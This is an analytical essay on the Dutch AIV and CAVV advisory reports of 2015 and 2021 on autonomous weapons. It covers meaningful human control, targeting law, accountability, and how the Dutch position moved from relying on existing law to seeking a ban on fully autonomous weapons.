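# Dutch government advice on autonomous weapons: the AIV and CAVV reports of 2015 and 2021

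## The two advisory bodies and the questions the government asked

Two standing bodies of outside experts advise the Dutch government and parliament on international matters. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) covers foreign policy broadly, while the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) covers legal questions. They have written two joint reports on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once a person has activated them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) held that existing law was enough as long as people kept meaningful control over the decision to use such weapons. The government asked for an update in 2020, and *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, rules for other autonomous weapons, and investment.

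The Dutch armed forces already owned weapons that came close to being autonomous. Their frigates carry the Goalkeeper, a gun system that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, and the Patriot air-defence missile has a similar automatic mode. Operators watch both systems continuously and can shut them down. Israel's Harpy is more autonomous. It flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks radar installations that match its programmed criteria, and nobody can call off the attack once the weapon is activated.

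### Who the advisers are

The AIV and the CAVV both came out of an overhaul of the Dutch advisory system. On 1 January 1997 the state abolished its existing advisory bodies or removed their advisory tasks, according to the government's explanatory memorandum (*Memorie van toelichting*) to the bill that created the AIV. The *Kaderwet adviescolleges* (Advisory Bodies Framework Act) of 1996 sets the general rules for the bodies that replaced them. The AIV and the CAVV also each have their own founding act, and both formally date from 1 January 1998.

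Under the *Wet op de Adviesraad internationale vraagstukken* (1998), the AIV advises the government and both chambers of parliament on international affairs, especially human rights, peace and security, development cooperation and European integration. It has a chair and eight members, and four permanent committees prepare its reports. The foreign minister, in agreement with the other ministers concerned, can add up to fifteen outside specialists to those committees.

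The CAVV has a narrower field. It also advises the government and parliament, but on how to interpret international law and whether new law is needed. Its work programme for 2021 described its work as legal by definition and Dutch policy as outside its primary field, though it does discuss policy where the implications of a legal position are obvious. The question of autonomous weapons was partly military, partly ethical and partly legal, so it suited neither body alone. Ministers had already had the two bodies report jointly on cyber warfare in 2011.

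The government appoints the members of both bodies by royal decree, for terms of up to four years, renewable twice. It must choose them for their expertise, and civil servants may not join a body that advises on subjects they handle at work. But the ministers who receive the advice help choose the advisers. According to the CAVV's *Advisory committee*, the foreign minister proposes the CAVV's members, who choose their own chair. The Staatscourant's *Besluit van 27 februari 2006* (2006) records an AIV nomination that the foreign minister made in agreement with the defence minister.

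The two bodies are independent in law, and each body's secretary answers only to that body for its work, but some members have been ministers. Joris Voorhoeve co-signed the AIV's founding act as defence minister in 1998 and sat on the council in 2015. Bert Koenders signed the 2015 request for advice as foreign minister and is now the AIV's chair, according to its *Advisory Council* listing.

### From request to reply

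A minister or either chamber of parliament can submit a written request for advice, and an advisory body can also advise on its own initiative. Under the framework act, two bodies must advise jointly if the requester asks them to. They may set up a mixed committee to prepare the text, but the bodies themselves adopt it. At least half the members must be present, a majority of those present decides, and a member who disagrees may attach a separate note. In practice, the CAVV works by consensus.

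The minister does not have to follow the advice but must respond to it. Within three months of receiving a report the government requested, the minister must give both chambers the government's view or explain why the response will take longer. The government once wanted to drop this duty, and the Raad van State (2013), the council that reviews draft legislation, examined a bill to do so. The duty was still in force a decade later. It required two successive governments to put a position in writing in response to the reports on autonomous weapons.

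A joint committee of eight, four from each body, prepared the 2015 report. Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant general and AIV member, chaired it. Isabelle Duyvesteyn, Bibi van Ginkel and Mirjam van Reisen also came from the AIV and its committees, and Terry Gill, Larissa van den Herik, Hans Lammers and Wouter Werner came from the CAVV. Another retired general, Cees Homan, served as corresponding adviser. Three officials from the foreign ministry and two from the defence ministry acted as liaison officers.

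The committee also consulted four outside experts, whom the AIV and CAVV thank in the foreword. Jeroen van den Hoven is a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). L.J.H.M. Kester worked on sensor systems at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, and M.M. Louwerse held a chair in cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence in Tilburg. Miriam Struyk, a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, ran the security and disarmament programme at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against them. The committee consulted her while drafting the report, but she had no vote on the text. Two doctoral students attended the meetings as observers.

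Ministers sent the request on 7 April 2015 and wanted an answer in time for the autumn budget debate. The AIV adopted the report on 2 October and the CAVV on 12 October. The government replied on 4 March 2016 and endorsed the report's main conclusion.

### The rules any weapon must meet

Much of the Dutch argument depends on a few rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight.

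The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. A soldier who is fighting is a military target but stops being one once badly wounded or trying to surrender, even though a sensor may detect the same uniform and rifle.

Proportionality limits attacks on otherwise lawful targets. A commander may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Levelling an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper would clearly violate this rule. Most cases are less clear, and the test is what a reasonable commander would have decided in good faith with the information available at the time.

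The rule of precaution requires an attacker to take care before and during an attack. The attacker has to check the target, choose a weapon and a moment that spare civilians, and warn the population where possible. The rule also applies when circumstances change. If a crowded bus drives onto a bridge shortly before a planned strike, the attacker has to hold off when the harm to the passengers would now be excessive.

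These three rules apply to the use of a weapon, but states must also review weapons earlier. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges them to determine whether a new weapon is lawful when they develop or acquire it. In the Netherlands, the Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons (AIRCW) does this. It consists of military personnel and defence officials who advise the defence minister. A laser designed to blind people permanently would fail the review because a treaty bans it. A rifle would pass, though a soldier could still use it to commit a war crime. The legal dispute is roughly about whether autonomous weapons are more like the laser or the rifle.

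### The 2013 report on armed drones

The CAVV had touched on autonomy before anyone asked about it directly. On 5 January 2013 foreign minister Frans Timmermans requested advice on armed drones. He sent the questions to a parliamentary committee that had inquired about them (Timmermans, 2013, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). The CAVV's *Armed drones* (2013) covers the lawfulness of drone attacks inside and outside armed conflict, and whether they require new law.

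The CAVV concluded that armed drones are not prohibited weapons and that in legal terms they are no different from fighter aircraft or artillery. A state that wants to use one abroad needs the same justification as for any other force: the consent of the state concerned, a mandate from the UN Security Council, or self-defence. The CAVV also saw some advantages in drones, which can circle above a target for longer than a fighter jet and wait for a moment when fewer civilians are nearby.

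The cabinet replied within three months. In *Kabinetsreactie op advies nr. 23*, Timmermans and Hennis-Plasschaert (2013) agreed that international law had no gaps on this point and that respect for the existing rules was what mattered. They disagreed with the CAVV on one technical matter. The CAVV gave humanitarian law priority wherever it conflicts with human rights law, while the ministers preferred to apply whichever provision is more specific to the case. By 2015 the advisers were using the ministers' approach.

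The CAVV's drones report included an statement that remained influential long afterwards: the same legal framework applies to every weapon, "whether or not it is wholly or partly autonomous". This is hard to dispute, but it is a weaker claim than the CAVV's other conclusion, that the existing framework is adequate. The CAVV had drawn that conclusion about drones, and PAX (2015) pointed out that drones differ crucially from autonomous weapons because they remain under human control, albeit at a distance. The rules on distinction and proportionality may well apply to a weapon that finds its own targets, but that does not mean a commander can be confident of obeying them when using it.

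### How autonomous weapons reached the international agenda

In 2013, while the CAVV was still working on drones, Christof Heyns presented a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council. Heyns was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert appointed by the council. The report was about "lethal autonomous robotics", weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns believed such weapons violate human dignity, and he called for a moratorium to give states time to reach an international agreement on the weapons' future.

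The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that includes PAX, began in the same year. Its central objection is that letting machines make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line. In July 2015, while the Dutch committee was at work, more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs called in an open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

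States took the matter to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Experts met there informally in May 2014 and April 2015 but could not agree even on what an autonomous weapon is. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single member can block a protocol on autonomous weapons. The rule also applies to drafting. For 2024 and 2025, members told their expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument "by consensus", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

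The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of these debates. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the discussion through a series of reports and policy papers. The organisation, named after the provision on weapon reviews, argued in these papers for human control over individual attacks, a more demanding standard than control over the general decision to send a weapon into battle.

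The word "meaningful" matters because hardly any government would say that it wants weapons outside human control, so a bare promise of control commits it to very little. *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, gives the example of defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome. They detect a threat and respond within seconds, which leaves the operator little to do beyond switching them on and off. It is debatable whether the operator's presence amounts to control. "Meaningful" rules out the emptiest kinds of supervision but does not settle how much is enough. This vagueness probably helped the phrase spread among people who disagreed about most other things.

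### The request of April 2015

Before requesting advice, the Dutch government had told parliament in November 2013 that the armed forces were not developing autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so. In the request, Koenders and defence minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert repeated that every weapon must meet the requirements of international law. They wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist but were "no longer a fanciful idea". They noted that participants in the first CCW meeting had seemed to converge on meaningful human control as an ethical test, though their opinions on what it meant differed widely.

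The ministers put five questions to the advisers:

1. What role can autonomous weapons, and autonomous functions within other weapons, play in military action now and in the future?
2. How might accountability for the use of force change, given the ethical issues, and could meaningful human control or some other concept help?
3. Does the debate on autonomous weapons give reason to add to or amend the CAVV's 2013 position on the legal framework?
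4. What do the advisers think of Heyns's call for a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons?
5. How can the Netherlands best contribute to the international debate?

In 2013 the CAVV had said that the same law applies to every weapon and that this law was adequate for drones. The government combined the two statements in its question about the legal framework and asked whether "this position" still held. The advisers could easily reaffirm that the same law applies, but they needed a new argument about whether it was adequate, because the earlier one concerned aircraft flown remotely by a human pilot.

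When the Dutch government asked about accountability, it used the phrase "betekenisvolle menselijke interventie" (meaningful human intervention), but the English translation has "control" instead of "intervention". Intervention suggests that a person can step in while the weapon is operating. Control can also mean decisions made beforehand about where to send the weapon, for how long and against what type of target. A Harpy on its way to a radar station allows no intervention, yet someone who carefully chose the area and target type might still claim to control it.

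The ministers had asked about "the future" without specifying a period, and the advisers concentrated on the next ten years and looked more briefly at what might come later. Armex (2016), a Dutch defence magazine, approved of the limit because one can still survey a ten-year period to some extent. The limit also made the legal question easier to answer, since the advisers did not expect weapons entirely outside human control to appear within that time.

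## The 2015 report: existing law is enough if people control the decision to deploy

The advisers' argument that existing law is enough holds only if decisions made before launch count as meaningful human control. Critics attacked this assumption more than any other part of the argument.

### What counts as autonomous

The AIV and CAVV sorted weapons by the part people play in selecting and attacking a target, a process military writers call the loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks a target that somebody has chosen, as a Tomahawk cruise missile does. With a person on the loop, the weapon picks the target but an operator can intervene, as with the Goalkeeper. With people out of the loop, the weapon picks the target and nobody can stop the attack. The advisers defined only this last kind of weapon, such as the Harpy, as autonomous. These weapons attack targets that match preset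 criteria after people decide to deploy them.

The definition leaves out weapons whose human supervision is largely nominal. The advisers acknowledged that a Goalkeeper operator may be too slow to prevent a mistaken engagement and can then only switch the system off. Struijk and Ekelhof (2013) noted in *Killer robots* that operators of some systems have only a few seconds to veto an attack.

The advisers distinguished the narrow loop, in which a specific target is selected and attacked, from the wider loop, which runs from setting objectives to assessing the result. They argued that a weapon does not really decide anything in the narrow loop. It responds to what its sensors detect by following rules that people wrote, and people also fix the type of target, the area and the duration. The advisers therefore focused on the wider loop. A weapon would be beyond human control only if people had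 no part in that loop either, and the weapon chose its own military objective and the time and place of attack. They called such a weapon fully autonomous, thought it unlikely to appear for decades, and could not see why any state would want one.

### From objective to attack

The advisers modelled the wider loop on NATO's targeting process, which has six steps. Suppose a commander wants to stop an armoured column:

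1. The commander sets the objective, within the mandate for the operation and the law.
2. Staff identify and rank targets that serve the objective. They may list only military targets, and they also record what nobody may attack, such as hospitals.
3. They compare the available weapons with the targets and consider the danger to civilians.
4. The commander chooses a weapon and assigns a unit, using a detailed estimate of the likely civilian harm.
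5. The unit plans the mission, takes precautions and activates the weapon.
6. Staff assess the effect of the attack and whether it complied with the law.

An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of the fifth step. The advisers drew here on *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015), which concluded that states could lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they followed similar steps and people still made the critical decisions about when and how to use them.

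The advisers found no reason to think that autonomy alone makes a weapon unlawful, in the way that causing permanent blindness makes a laser weapon unlawful. But they did not believe that a machine could apply the law. They wrote that no weapon in the foreseeable future would be able to tell a civilian who has joined the fighting from one firing a gun in the air at a wedding. They also thought that, for the next ten years, no weapon would be able to weigh military advantage against civilian harm in most situations.

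The advisers concluded from these limitations that a person must make the legal judgment before deployment, and must not use the weapon unless compliance is almost certain. Existing law would then forbid the dangerous uses, whereas campaigners took the same limitations as a reason for a ban. The advisers expected the weapons to be acceptable mainly at sea, under water, in the air and in sparsely populated areas. They thought lethal use in police work would almost always violate human rights law.

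This argument is stronger than the slogan "existing law is enough" suggests. It depends on commanders being able to predict well enough what will happen after they can no longer intervene, but it doesn't require that the weapons be clever or that commanders may use them freely.

### Three components and a school bus

The advisers adopted a three-part account of meaningful human control from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to ensure the attack is lawful. Designers and armed forces must test the weapon realistically and train the people who use it.

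An operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, fails this test. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may pass, because the instruments can supply enough information for a lawful decision. The advisers preferred "meaningful human control" to "judgment" and "predictability" because they thought each of those terms covered only part of what mattered.

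How much control people keep after launch depends on the limits they set. The advisers used an example from the NGO Article 36, in which a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape might attack a school bus. This is more likely if the weapon searches for longer or over a larger area, if its target criteria are broader, or if more civilian objects fit them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten civilian vehicles an hour cross the search area and the weapon mistakes one in fifty for a target. A one-hour search would then produce an average of 0.2 mistaken matches, or one every five missions. A twelve-hour search of an area with twice the traffic would average almost five. Broader criteria, such as any large warm vehicle instead of a particular tank, would raise the number further, while on an empty stretch of desert it might be close to zero. The risk varies this much even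 though a commander has formally decided to deploy the same weapon in each case.

The example supports the advisers' claim that people can exercise real control in advance. It also shows that a decision to deploy is not enough by itself to ensure such control. The advisers did not specify a level of risk at which control stops being meaningful.

### The cabinet accepts the argument

In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) accepted the definition and agreed that meaningful human control required no new rules. They adopted the advisers' proposal for an interpretive guide explaining how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and promised to put the proposal to the CCW in April 2016. They also said that whenever they bought weapons with autonomous functions, they would tell parliament that the AIRCW had reviewed the weapons.

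The advisers had written that nobody should use a weapon without meaningful human control. The ministers went a little further and rejected developing fully autonomous weapons as well as using them, because a state could not meet its legal obligations with such weapons.

In *Killer robots*, a policy brief of April 2016 subtitled "the cabinet does not see the problem", the campaign group PAX welcomed the emphasis on human control but called the cabinet's version of it meaningless. PAX also thought the cabinet was too relaxed about the pace of technology, trusted weapon reviews too much, and paid too little attention to what would happen once dictators and armed groups had these weapons.

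Five parties in the lower house of parliament then submitted written questions, which the ministers answered on 30 May (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2016). The parties included Labour (PvdA), which was in government, and the opposition Socialist Party (SP), the liberal D66 and the green GroenLinks. They pressed the ministers hardest on whether a decision taken before launch could count as control over what followed.

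### Must people control each attack?

PAX (2015) called the loop a "loophole" in its first response to the report. PAX argued that the advisers had defined the problem away by stretching the loop to cover the whole targeting process, because almost any weapon is under human control if control can end at launch. The NGO Article 36 also wanted human control over individual attacks.

An attack that was lawful when the commander approved it may no longer be lawful when it happens. PAX gave the examples of an enemy tank driving into a populated area, fleeing civilians approaching the target, and soldiers surrendering after launch. PAX also asked who would limit the criteria, which could allow a weapon to search one street or a whole country, for an hour or a month, and to attack everyone in uniform or every male over sixteen.

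The advisers had anticipated part of this. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack. The advisers replied that people had used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult. This is true, but a catapult stone lands within seconds, while a weapon that searches for hours leaves far more time for a bus to arrive or a soldier to surrender.

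The ministers gave a better answer when they told the Tweede Kamer that a commander who expects relevant changes must not use the weapon, and that very few situations would qualify with current technology. This seems sufficient for a short search over open sea. It becomes less convincing as the search gets longer, because the rule of precaution also requires an attacker to call off an attack that has become unlawful. A commander who cannot recall the weapon has to rely on a forecast that the attack will remain lawful.

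GroenLinks proposed a clearer limit: at least one person must be on the loop, able to intervene. This would allow the Goalkeeper and exclude the Harpy. The ministers refused to require that intervention be possible after launch, but also wrote that there must be meaningful human control "at every attack", even when one weapon carries out several. These positions are compatible only if the decision to deploy can count as human control over all the attacks that follow. When the SP asked where control ends, the ministers replied that they could not give an exact boundary because every situation is different.

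Both sides claimed some support from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). PAX wrote that the ICRC wanted people to keep control over selecting and attacking targets. The ministers quoted a more tentative ICRC statement that it was "unclear" whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control during the attack. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, had told the CCW in April 2015 that limiting a weapon's area and time of operation in advance was a potentially useful interpretation of meaningful human control. His view supports the advisers' position, though he had not said how tight the limits should be.

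#### What happens before the weapon is launched

Merel Ekelhof, who had attended the advisers' committee as an observer, later studied the targeting process through documents, military exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), she found that target selection begins long before anyone launches a weapon. Staff analyse how an enemy system works, check the intelligence, test each target against the law and the commander's objectives, and present it to a board. She cites one estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting.

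This supports the advisers' decision to look beyond the moment of attack, but it also shows a weakness in their argument, because people could take part in every step of the wider loop and still understand less of what they approve. Software already helps to choose munitions and estimate civilian harm, and Ekelhof warned that such technology could weaken human control over the process if armed forces introduce it carelessly.

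The targeting process is also less orderly in an emergency. Ekelhof points out that NATO could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of a surprise attack and then have to react to events. She leaves self-defence out of her analysis because it involves no elaborate targeting process. Defence against incoming missiles is the least controversial use of autonomy, but the six steps contribute little to its safety, which comes mainly from simple surroundings, narrow target criteria and supervision.

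#### The Delft conditions

Jeroen van den Hoven, a TU Delft philosopher whom the committee had consulted, and his colleague Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed another way of judging control in 2018, based on two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, "tracing", requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

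A weapon that cannot tell a bus from an army lorry would fail the tracking condition on a busy road, however carefully somebody authorised the mission. A weapon could also fail the tracing condition even if a person approved every shot, because that person might not understand what the machine was proposing. On the Delft account, therefore, neither human approval of each attack nor a properly documented decision to deploy guarantees control.

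It also makes control partly an engineering problem, and the advisers treated it as one when they recommended "morally responsible engineering". This worried PAX. At a debate reported by Militaire Spectator (2017), the TNO researcher Kester said that systems would have to understand what they were doing and be able to cooperate with people, and that AI researchers still knew little about how to achieve this. Miriam Struyk of PAX answered that faith in technical solutions had not always turned out well. PAX wanted a treaty to define meaningful human control and set out how to enforce it.

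PAX objects that handing over the decision to kill means handing over morality, which would be wrong even if the weapon obeyed the law perfectly. The advisers replied that the person who deploys the weapon still intends the use of force. The ministers agreed that this made the ethical questions "not problematic", but added that this did not mean "always good". The reply succeeds only if it is enough to intend the destruction of anything that fits a description, without anybody deciding about the particular people who will die.

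### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

In April 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic had published *Mind the Gap*, which warned that nobody might be legally responsible for violations by fully autonomous weapons. The AIV and CAVV thought accountability would shift from the soldier who chooses a target for his rifle to the commander who decides to deploy the autonomous weapon, and possibly also to the soldier who activates it.

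Both sides agreed that the rule holding commanders criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes does not extend to weapons, because a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot be punished. Any case against a commander therefore has to rest on the commander's own conduct.

Holding a commander liable is straightforward if he or she deliberately uses the weapon to kill civilians, but harder in cases of recklessness. Under Dutch law a commander can be liable for knowingly accepting a substantial risk that a war crime will result. The advisers thought this could cover using a weapon in a situation it was not designed for, or leaving it to badly trained operators.

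The International Criminal Court applies a stricter test. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause the consequences of an act or be aware that they will occur "in the ordinary course of events". A commander who sends out the vehicle-hunting weapon knowing that there is a one-in-five chance of hitting a bus may be reckless, but does not know that a bus will be hit.

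The advisers conceded that most scholars read Article 30 as excluding recklessness, and that the Court's case law tends the same way. If that reading is right, they wrote, "there would be an accountability gap". They answered that the Court could still interpret the article differently and that every national legal system has some form of recklessness. But national law is of limited help when a government will not put its own commanders on trial, and the Court exists largely for cases in which states are unwilling or unable to prosecute.

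The report's summary omits this concession and states that there is no gap as long as people decide on deployment. The ministers repeated that conclusion, also without the concession. They also used the advisers' definitions when they answered Human Rights Watch, which counted as "fully autonomous" every out-of-the-loop weapon and any weapon whose supervision is too limited to matter. The ministers could therefore agree that fully autonomous weapons were unacceptable while defending some of the weapons that Human Rights Watch meant by the term.

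D66 asked who would be responsible for violations caused by malfunctions or programming errors. The ministers replied that existing law was sufficient and that realistic testing would ensure human control. Testing can make accidents rarer, but it does not determine who is responsible for them. The advisers addressed the question more directly, saying that a commander who accepts a significant risk of malfunction may be reckless, and that otherwise the case resembles the failure of any other weapon.

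This is reasonable, since not every missile that goes astray leaves someone criminally liable. The worry is that autonomy will make such cases more common. The advisers expected the risk of failure to rise as systems became more complex and interconnected. They noted that manufacturers could install data recorders to help investigators. These would make it easier to find out who had decided what, but an honest mistake would still not be a crime.

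### A moratorium on what?

Heyns proposed a moratorium on testing, production, acquisition and use. The advisers considered it neither desirable nor feasible. They saw no need to suspend work on technology that people could use lawfully for at least the next ten years, and they wanted research to continue so that the government would understand the technology.

The advisers' practical objections to a moratorium were stronger. Civilian companies develop much of the relevant technology, and the same software may steer a car or a weapon. Inspectors can look for plutonium or uranium, but they would struggle to prove that code belonged to a weapon. They would need access to civilian and military companies, which many states would refuse. States also disagreed about definitions, so the advisers asked, "a moratorium on what?" Only five countries had said at the CCW that they would support a moratorium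 or a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

The question about definitions is a weaker objection to a moratorium than it seems, because the advisers had already defined a fully autonomous weapon and opposed its use. They could have recommended a moratorium on weapons that met their definition. Their point about verification applies mainly to controlling the spread of the technology. A rule against using certain weapons does not need the same inspections. States banned blinding lasers, for example, without inspecting one another's laser laboratories. As PAX pointed out, states had added bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions to the general law of war.

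GroenLinks objected that chemical weapons also rely on civilian technology, yet states had banned them. The ministers replied that chemical weapons use equipment and substances from a fairly limited range of industries, whereas autonomous software is used in everything from cars to banking. That difference would make a ban on autonomous weapons harder to enforce, but a ban could still be useful. The ministers' own rejection of fully autonomous weapons suggests that they saw some value in declaring a limit.

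During the foreign affairs budget debate of 19 November 2015, the government had already responded to a motion by the GroenLinks member Rik Grashoff on a moratorium on developing fully autonomous robot weapons. In their letter the following March, the ministers said they understood the public's concern but shared the advisers' view that a moratorium was unfeasible. They added that the ICRC thought so too. The Netherlands Red Cross corrected them, saying that the ICRC was not calling for a moratorium but had expressed no opinion on whether one was feasible. The ministers passed the correction on to parliament in May.

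By then, states' positions had begun to shift. The ministers counted twelve of the 121 CCW members as wanting additional restrictions, a broader category than support for a moratorium. The Netherlands sided with the large majority that wanted a group of experts to discuss the subject without a mandate to negotiate new rules.

The advisers had recommended reviewing their report after five years because the technology was changing quickly. PAX thought this far too passive and quoted AI researchers who expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, not decades. When the PvdA and D66 asked whether the review could come sooner, the ministers said they would reconsider their position earlier if the technology or the international debate required it.

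## The 2021 report: ban fully autonomous weapons, regulate the rest and invest

The government asked for the five-year review on 30 June 2020, a few months early. The AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* cited rapid progress in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) and new insights from the international talks. The ministers asked nine questions this time and also wanted to know how terrorist groups might use such weapons. The advisers grouped the questions into broader themes and finished their report on 3 December 2021, ten days before the CCW's five-yearly review conference.

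Jan Broeks, another retired lieutenant general, chaired the joint committee. Larissa van den Herik and Bibi van Ginkel returned from the 2015 committee. The committee consulted 21 experts, including Merel Ekelhof, Daan Kayser of PAX and three specialists from Dutch military intelligence.

### Why the advisers moved

Humanitarian law had not changed since 2015, but the AIV and CAVV saw far more military activity. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Harpys and other loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Israel flew swarms of AI-controlled drones over Gaza. Islamic State had attacked with drones in 2017, and the advisers expected cheap commercial technology to reach more armed groups.

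Some of the advisers' evidence is weaker than it looks. They cited a rise in American drone spending from €3.3 billion in 2010 to an estimated €14 billion in 2021, and 473 American drone strikes between 2009 and 2015. But crews fly the Reaper, a large American attack drone, by remote control, as the advisers pointed out. These figures are evidence that unmanned warfare has grown, but they are little help in estimating how many weapons choose their own targets.

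Parliament had also become impatient. In April 2019, *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s.* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019), signed by members of eight parties, urged the government to seek binding international rules on "new potential weapons of mass destruction". The motion concerns cheap new weapons that could kill on an unprecedented scale. It never mentions autonomous weapons, although the advisers later wrote that it explicitly condemned them. Ministers did include autonomous weapons when they reported on the motion. In September 2019 they repeated to the Tweede Kamer that they rejected fully autonomous weapons, but they did not want a treaty written only with possible future weapons in mind.

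Salima Belhaj of D66 found this insufficient. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021), she proposed a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control and ban fully autonomous weapons. She also wanted the government to list the targeting steps that a person must carry out, and to keep Dutch, EU and NATO money out of the development of fully autonomous weapons. She cited a February 2021 Ipsos poll in which 59 per cent of Dutch respondents opposed using such weapons in war.

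The advisers complained that Belhaj had not clearly separated fully autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. This is unfair, because she called the distinction crucial and explained it. In her view, a weapon that attacks by itself for a short time in a small area can be acceptable, since those limits let the user control its effects. A fully autonomous weapon is one that nobody can use this way, for instance because its time and area cannot be limited, or because it learns and then acts on what it has learned without approval.

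Others thought the debate was overheated. In *Onbemand onbekend onbegrepen onbemind*, a columnist for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, attributed the "killer robots" label partly to prejudice and ignorance. The columnist suggested reading Belhaj's proposal in that light, and as an example of the Dutch tendency to teach the world right from wrong.

The cabinet answered Belhaj on 28 June 2021 in the *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The ministers held that existing law was enough for the time being but needed more guidance on its interpretation. They counted the Netherlands in a large middle group with the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden, while about thirty countries wanted a ban. They promised to reconsider their position once the new advice arrived.

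### A ban and an investment programme

The advisers recommended that the government pursue an explicit ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons, together with rules for semi-autonomous ones, preferably in a new protocol to the CCW. They also recommended investing in semi-autonomous weapons with allies, and gave the example of an incoming hypersonic missile, which is too fast for a person to react to.

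The AIV and CAVV supported investment in these weapons "provided they are regulated". But they thought rivalry between the great powers had made international agreement less likely, and they did not say that purchases should wait for a treaty. The Netherlands would therefore probably buy these weapons under its own rules for years while it argued for international ones.

The advisers argued that a ban would only make existing law explicit. They reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon cannot apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and no person applies them for it, so any use of it is already unlawful. They had opposed such weapons for the same reason in 2015, but by 2021 they had changed their minds and wanted states to write the prohibition down.

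The claim holds for use, but a ban on development would go further, because the three rules govern attacks and do not by themselves stop a state from building and testing a weapon it could never lawfully fire. A ban would also outlast the technical limitations that justify it. The advisers wrote that fully autonomous weapons could not "(yet)" apply the law, but doubted that algorithms ever would, because proportionality requires ethical judgment as well as legal rules. Anyone who expects machines to improve would need that ethical argument, or another one, to support a permanent ban.

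The advisers still rejected a moratorium, for much the same reasons as in 2015. Those objections also apply to a ban, so the advisers' preference for a ban makes sense only if it covers a narrow and well-defined class of weapons.

### Control at every stage

The advisers dropped the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop", which had not helped the international talks. They replaced them with a five-level scale that Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, had developed and that Amoroso and Tamburrini had elaborated:

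1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. The weapon suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. The weapon selects targets, and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. The weapon selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can abort the attack.
5. The weapon selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals set during planning or activation, without further human involvement.

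The advisers wrote that weapons at level five are unlawful because they lack human control, and that some form of meaningful control remains at the other levels. The scale is clearer than the old terms, but it shows only who does what, not how well they do it. A person at level three may approve every target because the computer is usually right. The advisers knew of this danger, called automation bias, and wanted designers to counter it.

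They therefore spread human control across all stages of a weapon's life, using a model that the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law, drew up for them. Developers must design the weapon so that people can understand and direct it. The state that buys it must test it and review its legality. Commanders then decide where to use it, and operators monitor it and override it if necessary. The more autonomous the weapon is, the earlier people have to exercise control.

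The advisers proposed five criteria for regulation, drawing partly on work by the ICRC:

- **Target.** Extensive autonomy may be acceptable for shooting down incoming projectiles. It is harder to justify against people.
- **Duration.** Conditions change over time and civilians may arrive, so a highly autonomous weapon may operate only for a limited period.
- **Area.** The area must also be limited, and the intended targets clearly defined.
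- **Circumstances.** Many civilians nearby call for less autonomy. Measures that keep civilians out allow more.
- **Human-machine interaction.** Users must understand the consequences of deployment and be able to monitor the weapon and intervene, especially if it may kill. The weapon should switch itself off if it malfunctions or exceeds its planned time or area.

These are much the same factors that were decisive in the school-bus example of 2015. The advisers now wanted them to guide regulation, which is an improvement, but gave no numbers. A navy and a peace group could both accept that duration must be "limited" and still disagree about whether six hours is too long.

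#### Attacks on people

In May 2021, the ICRC had called for new binding rules and opposed any use of autonomous weapons against people. The advisers disagreed. They thought a semi-autonomous weapon under meaningful human control could lawfully attack combatants, or civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and that in some scenarios the risk to other civilians would be minimal. They ruled out attacks on anyone else, including suspected war criminals. They also said that lethal force must always remain under human control in peacetime.

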